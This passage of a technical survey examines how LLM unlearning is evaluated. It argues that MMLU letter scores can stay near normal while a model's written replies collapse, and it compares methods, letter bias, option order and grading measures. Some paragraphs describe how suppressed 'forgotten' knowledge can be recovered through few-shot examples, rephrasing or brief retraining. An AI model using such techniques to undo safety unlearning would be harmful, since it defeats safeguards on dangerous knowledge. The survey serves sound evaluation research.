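A low win rate doesn't always mean broken text. Singh and colleagues attribute the low win rates of GradDiff and the KL method largely to repeated single tokens. GradDiff's variety score supports this explanation, and the scores of SimNPO and NPO suggest that they repeat themselves too. The KL method's variety score is close to the original model's, so repetition probably explains less of its losses. DPO and RMU also have variety scores close to the original's. Their replies lose to the original's more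 often than they win, but they probably don't get stuck repeating themselves.

RMU has the lowest MMLU score apart from gradient ascent, yet its win rate is higher than those of SimNPO, NPO and GradDiff. In the tuning runs, raising RMU's learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00007 cut MMLU from 58.6% to 49.6% but barely changed the win rate, which went from 0.39 to 0.38. RMU may have removed knowledge that everyday instructions seldom call for, in which case the drop in MMLU reflects a real loss that doesn't show up in the win rate.

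Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters whose original MMLU score was 63.4%. NPO and JensUn both removed nearly all the targeted knowledge. NPO scored 62.7% on MMLU with a win rate of 0.31, and JensUn scored 59.9% with a win rate of 0.51. A team choosing between these two models by MMLU would pick the NPO model, even though its replies had become clearly worse.

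### Tuning with MMLU as the guide

Because researchers choose among many trained versions, it matters how the two measures behave across a series of settings. Singh and colleagues varied the retain weight for GradDiff on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this time with longer training and with win rates from 100 prompts:

| Retain weight | Forget questions still answered (%) | MMLU (%) | Variety score | Win rate |
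|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 58.4 | 339 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 59.5 | 349 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 59.6 | 351 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 16 | 60.3 | 361 | 0.29 |
| 0.98 | 67 | 60.1 | 265 | 0.18 |

At a retain weight of 0.8, the model answers only 8% of the forget questions and has exactly the same MMLU score as the original. But its replies won fewer than a third of the comparisons, and its variety score nearly halved. Anyone reporting only the first two numbers would call the run a success.

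With a retain weight of 0.98, the model still answered 67% of the forget questions, yet it had the lowest win rate in the series, so forgetting can hardly explain the low win rate. GradDiff's retain loss trains the model on questions with answers of a few words, and accuracy on those training questions rose from 52.6% to 84.4%. The model may have started to answer everything in a few words. Short replies would lose comparisons on prompts that ask for more, and they would also lower the variety score because they contain few word sequences. If so, some of the lost win rate in these experiments comes from the retain training rather than the forgetting. Whatever the cause, the MMLU score did not reveal the change, since it stayed above the original model's score.

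Tuning did not fix SimNPO's failure either. Across six retain weights, its MMLU score stayed between 57.9% and 58.4% and its win rate between 0.06 and 0.12. A higher learning rate lowered its MMLU score to 46.4%, but its win rate at that setting was 0.01.

These models could sometimes still write short answers. In the main experiment, Singh and colleagues asked open questions about neighbouring events that the models hadn't trained on, such as the Apollo 17 mission for the Challenger disaster. They limited replies to 50 tokens and had a model judge mark them. SimNPO got 50.4% right, against 60.1% for the original model, even though it lost almost every comparison on AlpacaEval. This is consistent with errors building up over longer replies, and with the retain training having rehearsed only short factual answers.

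NPO's accuracy on the same open questions depended heavily on the training data. When Singh and colleagues trained it for ten epochs with several paraphrases of each question, it got 44.8% right. When they trained it for 60 epochs with only the original wording, it got 14.1%. MMLU accuracy was 57.6% in the first case and 57.3% in the second.

### Gradient ascent at three learning rates

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) is a benchmark for removing what a model knows about famous people. Its forget set consists of paragraphs about each person instead of short questions and answers. Singh and colleagues removed ten people at once from Phi-3 Mini. For plain gradient ascent, which has no retain loss, they report three learning rates, and the results show the order in which the abilities disappeared:

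| Learning rate | Fill-in-the-blank forget questions still answered (%) | MMLU (%) | Reasoning | Factual questions | Variety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.0 | 63.4 | 37.6 | 15.3 | 708 |
| 0.00000003 | 73.3 | 63.2 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 708 |
| 0.00000007 | 4.3 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43 |

The reasoning score comes from Big-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and the factual one from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

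At the lowest rate, the model forgot little about the ten people and lost little of its general ability. At the middle rate, it forgot nearly everything about them but could no longer write usable text. It scored zero on reasoning and trivia, and its win rate was 0.01, meaning the judge preferred the original model's reply on practically every prompt. Its MMLU accuracy was still 57.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model kept 84% of the original's lead over guessing. MMLU accuracy fell a long way only at the highest rate, although the text was already unusable at the middle rate.

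The 57.2% score comes from ranking the answer options, not from text the model wrote. The zeros on the other two tests make sense if the model had to write those answers itself. Many Big-Bench-Hard tasks have a few fixed options, so a scoring method that always recorded a choice would have given the model some points by chance.

GradDiff's damage on the same benchmark was less obvious. Its MMLU accuracy of 61.6% and its win rate of 0.42 on everyday prompts together suggested only slight damage, but its reasoning score fell from 37.6 to 7.3.

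Models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO on RWKU still wrote well, with win rates of 0.48 and 0.47 and MMLU scores within a point of the original model's. But both still answered more than half of the fill-in-the-blank questions about the people they were meant to forget. Weak forgetting doesn't fully account for the difference, because SimNPO also forgot only part of its material in the first experiment, where its text failed badly. The form of the data may matter too, because RWKU provides paragraphs for training and the other forget set provides answers a few words long.

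DPO scored 61.9% on MMLU in this experiment but had a win rate of only 0.20. Its variety score was slightly above the original model's, while its accuracy on open questions about neighbouring subjects fell from 60.8% to 24.4%. It therefore probably lost more comparisons because of wrong or evasive answers than because of garbled ones.

### Correct rankings at vanishing probabilities

In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used several methods to remove WMDP biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, running each method with ten random seeds. After unlearning with GradDiff, one of these methods, average MMLU accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 58.1% for the original model. The researchers also had the models write answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and computed an entailment score, the share of replies that a language-inference model classified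 as entailing the reference answer. The score was 34.8% for the original model and 0.0% after GradDiff.

Ling and colleagues then took 500 questions from a perturbed version of MMLU, in which one wrong option of an ordinary question mentions something from the removed topic. They measured the log-likelihood of the complete correct answer, meaning its letter and its text together. They also let each model write an answer of up to 32 tokens and counted the degenerate replies, defined as empty, extremely short or highly repetitive ones. The accuracies in this table are for Zephyr-7B and cover the whole perturbed test, and the last two columns come from the 500 questions:

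| Method | Perturbed MMLU accuracy (%) | Mean log-likelihood of the correct answer | Degenerate replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.2 | −435.9 | 100 |
| GradDiff | 47.3 | −673.0 | 100 |
| RMU | 52.6 | −8.3 | 0 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 46.7 | −39.8 | 0.2 |
| RA² | 56.9 | −8.2 | 0.2 |

A log-likelihood of −3.5 corresponds to a probability of about 3%, and one of −673 to roughly one in $10^{292}$. The GradDiff model would never write the correct answer, and all of its replies were degenerate, but it ranked the correct option first on 47.3% of questions. This is consistent with damage that lowers the log-likelihoods of all four options by similar amounts. Plain gradient ascent gave the correct answers a higher log-likelihood than GradDiff did, but its accuracy was close to guessing. The likelihood of the correct answers is therefore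 a poor guide to whether the model still ranks them above the other options.

The accuracy and the degenerate replies may not have come from the same GradDiff models. The accuracy is an average over ten runs, while Ling and colleagues give one result per method for the 500 questions and name neither the seed nor the base model. The ten runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about seven points on ordinary MMLU. The entailment score of zero, on questions unrelated to the removed topic, is separate evidence that GradDiff's writing had collapsed.

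Another result in the same paper suggests less damage. On BLUR, a benchmark that mixes questions about removed and retained topics, Ling and colleagues measured the word overlap between each model's replies to questions about retained topics and the original model's replies. GradDiff scored 0.33 and gradient ascent 0.23, on a scale where the original scores 1. Models that wrote only degenerate text would be unlikely to score that high. Either Ling and colleagues used different models in the two tests, or the collapse was less complete on other kinds of question. The safest conclusion is that GradDiff can leave about half of the multiple-choice answers correct in a model that writes very little usable text, and that separate training runs can produce quite different models.

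### Removing one thing after another

An unlearning method that looks safe after one removal may fail after several. Developers will receive removal requests over time, and each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have already changed. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on ten books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, then removed the books one at a time. After unlearning, they measured general ability with MMLU and MT-Bench, the test of conversation and instruction-following. They removed all ten books from the Llama model but stopped at the sixth on Mistral, because many methods had collapsed by then.

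SCRUB's collapse on MT-Bench in the WMDP paper shows why it helps to test both multiple-choice accuracy and written text, but later work hasn't always done so. Ling and colleagues split the WMDP biology texts into four parts and applied their method, RA², to each in turn. MMLU accuracy fell gradually, from 57.4% after the first part to 53.3% after the fourth, and they concluded that the model remained in a usable range. They report only WMDP and MMLU accuracy for this experiment. GradDiff scored 50.8% on MMLU with the same base model but had an entailment score of zero, so a score of 53.3% can't establish that a model is still usable. RA² did much better than GradDiff on written answers after a single round, which makes a collapse less likely, but that result doesn't cover text written after four rounds.

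Some damage can occur before unlearning starts. Dou and colleagues trained their models on the books before removing them, and the benchmarks TOFU and MUSE also teach a model the forget set first. Fan and colleagues compared models before and after such training and found substantial drops on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. An evaluator who uses the trained model as the original will miss this damage.

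### Which methods show the gap

Fan and colleagues sort twelve unlearning methods into three families. Divergence-driven methods, including GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's. Representation methods such as RMU disturb the internal activations. Rejection-based methods train the model to refuse. Fan and colleagues argue that MMLU can't fully measure the damage from divergence-driven methods such as NPO, because these tend to make models forget more than they should.

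The results above mostly support them. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO all produced models with near-normal MMLU scores and low win rates, and NPO did so on both Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3 Mini. The exceptions are the RWKU runs of NPO and SimNPO, where the models forgot less. A divergence-driven loss therefore makes a gap between MMLU scores and win rates likely but not certain.

Plain gradient ascent belongs to this family too, but it usually damages both multiple-choice accuracy and text generation. It lowered MMLU to 23.4% on Llama-3.2-3B and 27.0% on Zephyr-7B, about what guessing gives, and from 72.9% to 36.2% on Qwen3-8B. Those scores alone are enough to reject the models. The Phi-3 Mini run is more dangerous because the damage is not evident from its MMLU score of 57.2%, though a slightly higher learning rate would have lowered the score enough to reveal it.

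By contrast, none of RMU's 500 replies to perturbed MMLU questions were degenerate, and its entailment score on TruthfulQA was 34.5%, almost the same as the original's. When asked which pigment makes plants green, the RMU model named chlorophyll, while the gradient-ascent model wrote a string of punctuation marks. RMU's replies still weren't as good as the original's. Singh and colleagues found win rates between 0.37 and 0.47 on three models, and RMU typically made the correct answers to the perturbed questions about 120 times less probable. Counting degenerate replies also misses fluent but irrelevant text, like the RMU model's reply to the virus question in the previous section.

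RMU can also damage MMLU scores more than generated text. On Qwen3-8B, MMLU accuracy fell by 15.6 points, to 57.3%, while the entailment score fell only from 34.9% to 32.9%. Evaluating only written answers to TruthfulQA would have missed a large loss of knowledge.

The evidence on training towards a refusal is mixed. JensUn preserved the model's writing in experiments by Singh and colleagues, who proposed it. When Ling and colleagues applied it to WMDP, MMLU accuracy fell to 24.0% on Zephyr-7B and 26.1% on Qwen3-8B, so the models lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions as well as the ability to write. Ling and colleagues were comparing JensUn with their own method, and they were removing long technical texts rather than short historical facts. The KL method, which trains towards the same refusal as JensUn, kept a near-normal MMLU score but had a win rate of 0.36. Training towards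 a sensible reply therefore doesn't guarantee that a model with a normal MMLU score writes normally.

Most of these models have between three and eight billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Singh and colleagues also ran SimNPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where its win rate was 0.05, so the failing text isn't confined to the smallest models. They give no MMLU score for that run, so it is unclear whether the model kept a near-normal score while its text failed. They see no reason to doubt that their conclusions hold at larger sizes, but they haven't tested this, and Ling and colleagues note the same limitation. The largest model with both kinds of measurement is Qwen2.5-14B, whose written arithmetic collapsed after NPO.

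## Knowing the answer, choosing the letter and writing the answer

A model needs three abilities to answer an exam question in conversation. It has to know the answer, meaning that its weights hold the relevant information. It has to choose the right letter by linking that information to one of four symbols in a fixed prompt format. And it has to write a reply that a person can use. Letter scoring tests knowing and choosing together, so a model that knows the answer but mishandles the letters gets a low score. Letter scoring doesn't test writing, so a model can get a normal score even if it can't write out the answer it knows.

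### The case for MMLU as a retain test

The argument for using MMLU anyway rests on three premises:

- What users get from a model is the text it generates, so that is what unlearning should preserve.
- Among ordinary models, those that rank the answer letters better also write better text.
- Unlearned models are like ordinary models in this respect.

If all three are true, an unchanged MMLU score means that users will get text about as good as before.

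Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* that people rarely ask models multiple-choice questions. Instead, users ask open questions, check claims or look for a missing piece of information. Letter scoring is close to the real task in some cases, such as when a company uses a model only to sort documents by comparing the probabilities of a few labels. But most of the unlearned models described so far are chat models, which are built to write replies.

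The link between letter ranking and text has good evidence behind it in ordinary models. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, tested 80 base models, meaning models trained to predict text but not yet trained to follow instructions. They measured how well each one could compress 7,000 newly published documents, including fiction, news, scientific papers and code. A model that finds a text predictable can encode it in fewer bits, so the compression rate is

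$$\text{CR} = 100 \cdot \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{8n}$$

where $n$ is the size of the text in bytes. A rate of 10 means that the encoded text takes up a tenth of its original size, and lower is better. Tan and colleagues then ran MMLU with letter scoring and no solved examples. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings of the models, was −0.88 between MMLU accuracy and the compression rate on scientific papers and code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.78. It was −0.87 when they included fiction, news and encyclopaedia articles.

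MMLU also takes little compute to run, gives the same result every time and doesn't depend on a model judge. With about 14,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 58% is only 0.4 points, small enough to be useful for comparing dozens of training runs.

The correlation is still not enough for a retain test. Compression is teacher-forced, so it doesn't test the text that a model writes. A curve based only on parameter count also accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression across the 80 models, and MMLU accuracy generally rises with size too. A retain test compares two versions of one model with the same size, so evidence that larger models do better on both measures is of little use there.

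### What happens to the link after the weights change

In ordinary training, more parameters and more text make a model better at predicting words, ranking answer letters and writing, so any one of these abilities is a fair guide to the others. Unlearning changes the weights for a different purpose and may not change these abilities in proportion, so a model's skill at ranking answer letters may no longer show how well it writes.

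Other changes to trained weights can also break the link. Saidzoda, Abdusalomzoda and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B*, trained small add-ons to the weights of Qwen3 models on Tajik news and books. They measured the average loss per token on Tajik passages and the letter-scoring accuracy on 900 Tajik reading-comprehension questions. These measures are similar to the two in the study of 80 models. The loss fell by between 0.60 and 1.45 at every size, but accuracy didn't improve at 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. After training, one 1.7-billion-parameter model predicted Tajik text better than the original 8-billion-parameter model, with a loss of 2.40 against 2.74. However, it answered 33.3% of the questions correctly, while the larger model answered 57.9%.

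Loss and accuracy can still improve together. When Saidzoda and colleagues trained the largest model on about 375 million tokens of Tajik, its loss fell by 1.16 and its accuracy rose by 9.9 points. Elsewhere in the experiment, the text improved while the score stayed flat, whereas unlearning can damage the text without lowering the score. Judging by text alone can also mislead. In 2025 the team had assessed its models by reading their answers, and every model seemed to have improved because every model wrote Tajik.

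Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, tested the premise about unlearned models more directly. After removing WMDP biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, they had the models write answers to MMLU questions instead of choosing letters. A model judge then marked the answers from 0 to 10:

| Method | Readability | Specificity | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.53 | 3.45 | 3.64 |
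| GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 1.71 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 7.15 | 6.42 | 5.86 |

When asked for the founding date of the State of Israel, the GradDiff model wrote a repeating string of slashes and asterisks. Ling and colleagues separately trained GradDiff models from the same starting model, and those models still averaged 50.8% on MMLU.

The RMU row is odd because RMU has no obvious way of making a model write better than the original. The judge may have rewarded something about the style of the RMU answers, and small differences on this scale probably mean little. The scores of zero are much harder to dismiss. The results suggest that the RMU model is roughly ordinary and the GradDiff model isn't. An evaluator has to look at an unlearned model's text to find out whether the model is ordinary.

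### A model that always answers "A"

Letter scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) compressed a small Qwen model by restricting the weights in its main layers to three values. The compressed model scored 22.97% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing. It had chosen "A" on 13,852 of the 14,042 questions (98.6%), so its score mostly reflected how often "A" was correct.

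Malik and colleagues switched to scoring whole answers and found more ability than letter scoring had shown. Across ten tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge, the compressed model averaged 77.1% of the uncompressed model's performance. They chose those ten tests because the compressed model clearly did better than trivial guessing on them, so the average overstates how much performance it kept in general.

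MMLU was not one of the ten. The compressed model scored 27.3% on it under whole-answer scoring, but that is little evidence of whether it had kept the knowledge, because the uncompressed model scored only 27.0% that way, compared with 44.7% by letters. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the correct answer off the model's internal activations, recovered 43.8% of the answers from the uncompressed model and 26.2% from the compressed one. Further training reduced the share of questions the compressed model answered with "A" to 48%, but its accuracy rose only to 24.3%. So the model had a faulty letter output and had also lost most of the knowledge MMLU tests. An evaluator looking only at the letters couldn't have separated the two faults.

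A model that always gives the same answer can appear to succeed on both halves of an unlearning evaluation. On WMDP, a model that answered "A" every time would score around 25%, which is the target for successful forgetting. On a retain test where some answers are correct more often than others, a constant reply can look like perfect retention. The compressed model gave the same label to every sentence in CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, and scored 65.7%. The uncompressed model also scored 65.7%, so the ratio of their scores is 100%.

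Malik and colleagues guard against this by counting a result only if its accuracy beats both chance and always giving the most common answer by two standard errors. They also require balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, to beat chance by the same margin. Comparing how often an unlearned model and the original model chose each letter would reveal the worst cases without extra testing.

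### Letter choices and written answers in healthy models

The gap between choosing and writing exists before anyone unlearns anything. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two in six instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. They told the models to give only a single letter, ran each question ten times with the options in different orders, and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in the written reply. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the highest-ranked letter and the written reply pointed to different options. This table gives some of their results for MMLU, plus Gemma-7B from a follow-up, *Look at the Text* by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024):

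| Model | Correct by first-token letter (%) | Correct in the written reply (%) | Mismatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.9 | 66.3 | 9.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.9 | 41.0 | 51.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 30.2 | 50.8 | 56.8 |

Llama-2-7B's chosen letter and written reply disagreed on more than half the questions. Mistral-7B had almost the same accuracy under both procedures, but its two answers still differed on one question in ten, so similar accuracies don't show that the procedures measure the same thing.

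Part of the mismatch comes from scoring the letters at the wrong position. Llama 2 opens its replies with a space and Gemma usually opens with "Answer:", so the letter isn't the first token. When the follow-up scored the letters one or two tokens later in these models, the letter answers became slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written replies. Refusals account for some of the rest. Llama-2-7B refused every question in the MMLU subject on moral scenarios, which letter scoring doesn't detect.

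According to the follow-up, letter scoring, which ranks the answer options, was once reasonable because early base models followed instructions poorly and nobody could reliably interpret what they wrote in reply to an exam question. That reason is weaker for chat models, which can reply. The models tested are from 2023 and 2024, and agreement between the chosen letter and the written answer improves with size in the Llama 2 family, so the mismatch is probably smaller in current large models. But many unlearning experiments use models of about the size at which it was worst.

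In this table, written replies score higher than letter choices. Before unlearning, the diffusion model that Seo and Kim tested did worse when it had to write the answer. Since the gap can go either way in an undamaged model, the gap after unlearning is meaningful only when compared with the gap before.

A model can also solve a question in one format and fail it in another. Liu and colleagues rewrote 11,842 exam questions in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model got at least two of three paraphrases right. GLM4-9B solved only 12.1% of the test questions in all four formats. Training on more multiple-choice questions mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy and left the share solved in all four formats almost unchanged, while training on all four formats raised that share to 19.6%. A retain loss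 built from multiple-choice questions may therefore protect multiple-choice accuracy but do little to protect performance in other formats.

### Changing the order of the options

A model that knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears in the list, but often it doesn't, even without unlearning. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024), Llama-3-70B scored 72.1% on problem-solving subjects with the options in their usual order, but 64.5% on a metric that accounts for how its answers vary when the options are reordered.

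*Bits or permutations?* (2026) separates two causes of a model's overall preference for certain letters. Suppose an evaluator shows every option equally often in every position. A model that always picks the same option for a question will then choose A, B, C and D equally often, so any overall preference for a letter must come from questions on which the model's choice changes with the order. The spread in how often the model picks each letter is exactly the *flip rate* (the share of questions on which the choice changes) multiplied by the *skew* (the spread among those questions alone). If the choice changes on 40% of questions and the spread among them is 0.20, the overall spread is 0.08.

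Across 41 models, the flip rate varied with accuracy and the model's uncertainty, while the skew varied with its built-in preference for particular letters. In unlearning, a rising flip rate would therefore suggest that the model has become less certain of its answers, and a rising skew would suggest that training has changed its letter preferences. This is an extrapolation, because the study didn't test unlearned models. The flip rate is also worth reporting separately from accuracy, because *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found on MMLU that sensitivity to order can fall without any gain in accuracy.

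*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested a model before and after unlearning on ten four-option questions about claims targeted for removal, with each question's options in all 24 possible orders. The model got 227 of the 240 versions right before unlearning and 114 afterwards. A model that always picked the same letter would get exactly 60 right, because the correct option is in each position in six of the 24 orders. So the unlearned model kept some knowledge, or at least some preference for the right text. The total doesn't show whether it got about half the questions right in every order or every question right in about half the orders. Only in the second case would its answers depend on the order of the options.

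Models can score points on a multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models the options from legal exams without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45% of the time and the first 7.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 12.2% when the correct answer came first and 65.0% when it came last. Averaging over all positions removed the effect of this preference and left accuracy within 2.2 points of its value for the original order, so the models' success without the questions came from the options' content, not their position.

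If MMLU has similar clues in its options, a model could lose some of its ability to understand questions and keep part of its score. Running MMLU with the questions removed, before and after unlearning, would show how much of the score depends on reading them.

### Lost knowledge or lost expression

A defender of MMLU can accept all this and still object that a model can write bad text without having lost knowledge. Unlearning may have disturbed only the form of its replies, or taught it to refuse too readily. The letter score would then be a better measure of the model's knowledge than the text it writes.

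Unlearning can suppress an answer in one format without removing it from the model. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), researchers trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to memorise questions with their options in several orders. Of the forget-set questions that the models got wrong in the original order after unlearning, they answered 25% correctly in every other order tried. For a model retrained without the forget set, the figure was only 6%.

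Doshi and Stickland found the same problem in text models. Adding five solved questions before the prompt, or rephrasing the question in simple ways, raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks more than tenfold in some cases. Further training on unrelated data restored almost all of the performance the models had before unlearning.

These results concern knowledge the developer wanted to remove, but similar checks could show what happened to the knowledge the developer wanted to keep. Suppose an unlearned model writes nonsense in reply to an astronomy question. If it replies normally after seeing five solved examples, it had probably lost only the ability to use the answer format. If it still writes nonsense, the result is ambiguous. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may break down when it continues from its own output, which the examples can't prevent because they only give it clean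 text to start from.

Whole-answer scoring would show whether the model still ranks the correct text above the alternatives, but it is uninformative where the original model also scores near chance, as with the compressed Qwen model. Brief retraining on unrelated text could show whether an ability returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Any such test needs a comparison model that never had the ability. Training the compressed model for sentiment classification raised its score from 61.9% to 89.8%, which shows that it could learn the task but doesn't show that it already had the skill.

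Refusals need a test of their own, because a model that declines to answer may know the answer perfectly well. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) instructs the model to output exactly one letter and scores the letters' probabilities, so a refusal can't lower the result. It then records how far the correct letter is ahead of its best rival:

$$\text{margin}_i = s_i(a_i^*) - \max_{a \neq a_i^*} s_i(a)$$

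where $s_i(a)$ is the log-probability of letter $a$ on question $i$ and $a_i^*$ is the correct letter. A model that has only learned to refuse should keep a positive margin on most questions, and one that has forgotten the answers should have margins scattered around zero. The method also records how often the correct letter comes last, since a model that reliably ranks the right answer lowest still carries the information. Letter scoring is the right tool here, because the aim is to find out what the model knows apart from how it replies.

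However, refusals can spread to harmless questions. When Liao and colleagues trained a model on plain refusals, without text explaining which questions fell within the removed topic, its forgetting score rose but its written answers to ordinary MMLU questions got worse. They attribute this to rigid refusal patterns that the model applies too widely.

If tests show that an unlearned model retains its knowledge of astronomy but can't express it, that would help the developer, because a fault in expression is probably easier to repair than missing knowledge. It wouldn't help the model's users, who rely on its written answers to ordinary questions. They won't put five solved exam questions before each request, and they can't retrain the weights.

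Developers also have to treat suppressed knowledge differently on the forget set and the retain set. They have to assume that suppressed knowledge from the forget set is still present, because an attacker may be able to recover it. Ordinary users cannot recover suppressed knowledge from the retain set, so developers have to treat it as lost until the model can express it.

Further training to repair an unlearned model's writing before release could also bring back the removed material. Doshi and Stickland found that brief training on unrelated data can restore most of an unlearned model's forgotten knowledge. After any repair, the developer would therefore have to test forgetting again as well as the quality of the text.

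## Generated answers checked against a reference

To find out whether an unlearned model can still answer ordinary questions, an evaluator has to let it generate answers and then grade them. Grading is easiest when a question has a known correct answer, called the *reference*. For every MMLU question, the evaluator can remove the options from the prompt and use the text of the correct option as the reference.

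For the question about the Moon's phases, the reference is "The Sun lights half of it, and the share of that half we can see changes". Suppose that three unlearned models all still rank the letter B first, so each of them gets the point under letter scoring. Asked the same question without options, they write:

- a correct paraphrase, "As the Moon orbits, we see more or less of its sunlit side"
- a fluent wrong answer, "The Earth's shadow covers part of it, and the share we can see changes"
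- a garbled reply, "the of the of the of the of the of"

A good marking method should accept the first reply and reject the other two.

### Word overlap

The unlearning benchmarks MUSE, TOFU and RWKU all use ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The recall version divides its length by the length of the reference:

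$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of longest common subsequence}}{\text{number of words in the reference}}$$

The Moon reference has 16 words. The correct paraphrase shares only "the", "we" and "see" with it in order, so it scores 3/16, or 0.19. The wrong answer shares ten words and scores 0.63. The garbled reply shares "the of the of" and scores 0.25, more than the correct paraphrase.

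Singh and colleagues give a similar example with the reference "The capital of France is Paris". The correct replies "Paris is the capital of France" and "Of France, Paris is the capital" score 0.5 and 0.17, but the wrong reply "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83. Some of the penalty probably comes from the software, which seems to treat "The" and "the" as different words. Ignoring capitals and punctuation would raise the correct replies to 0.67 and 0.5, still below the wrong one.

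Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with human judgments on 360 forget-set queries answered by the models in their main experiment, and found that ROUGE-L separated correct from incorrect replies poorly. They also tested a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the question, the reference and the reply and answered yes or no. It agreed almost perfectly with the six human evaluators, who were unanimous on 96.7% of the samples. However, the evaluators saw the judge's verdict before deciding whether it was right, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

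Changing the measure can also change which method looks best. On one set of RWKU forget questions, GradDiff scored 1.6 on ROUGE and JensUn 1.8, so GradDiff seemed to have forgotten slightly more. Under the model judge, GradDiff answered 22.1% of the questions correctly and JensUn 6.1%. ROUGE only partly explains the reversal, because the judge's percentages count a question as remembered if the unlearned model answers any of several rewordings correctly.

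Word overlap has the same fault on retain questions. It takes points from an unlearned model that has lost no knowledge but phrases its answers differently, and it can leave most of the score intact when a model uses the usual phrasing but gets the facts wrong.

### Entailment

The entailment score is the share of replies that entail their reference, so it compares meaning instead of word overlap. Fan and colleagues give a language-inference model the unlearned model's reply as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis. The language-inference model then classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

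The order of the two texts matters. If the reference were the premise, the reply "The part we can see changes" would follow from it and count as correct, although it explains nothing. Fan and colleagues use the reply as the premise, so it has to contain everything in the reference. That can be too strict. The correct Moon paraphrase never states that the Sun lights exactly half of the Moon, so an inference model might classify it as neutral. This order is also lenient about extra text, so a correct sentence followed by 200 tokens of nonsense could still pass.

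Before each question, Fan and colleagues show the model two demonstrations of a concise answer, without entailment labels or feedback. The demonstrations are meant to keep a model that knows the answer from failing because it wrote the answer in an unexpected form.

Fan and colleagues then checked whether the results depended on the grader. They scored the same methods with a smaller inference model, a larger one and a model judge, GPT-4o-mini. Some of the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the WMDP forget set:

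| Method | Smaller inference model | Larger inference model | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ELM (erasing via language modelling) trains the model to answer as it would if prompted to act as a novice in the removed subject. All three graders ranked the methods in nearly the same order.

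Fan and colleagues also computed bootstrap intervals for the scores from the two inference models. They resampled the evaluation examples with replacement 1,000 times, recalculated the score each time, and took the middle 95% of the results. Under the smaller inference model, the interval is 0.68 to 0.73 for the original model and 0.14 to 0.18 for RMU. These intervals show how much the score depends on which questions were in the test. They don't include the variation between training runs, which can be larger, as it was in the GradDiff runs by Ling and colleagues.

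All of these scores are for the forget set, where the aim is a low score. NPO's 0.02 could mean that the model forgot the topic cleanly or that it can no longer write. Retain questions are scored the same way, but the aim is a high score, so a score near zero would be a bad result whether the model had lost the knowledge or the ability to write.

The graders agree most closely on NPO and SimNPO, where nearly every reply fails, and this agreement carries over only in part to retain tests. On fluent replies like the original model's, which make up most of a retain test, the model judge's scores were eight to ten points lower than the inference models'. An evaluator should therefore use the same grader for the original and the unlearned model and report both scores. The original model can score low even on harmless questions, as Ling and colleagues found on TruthfulQA.

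### Answer matching

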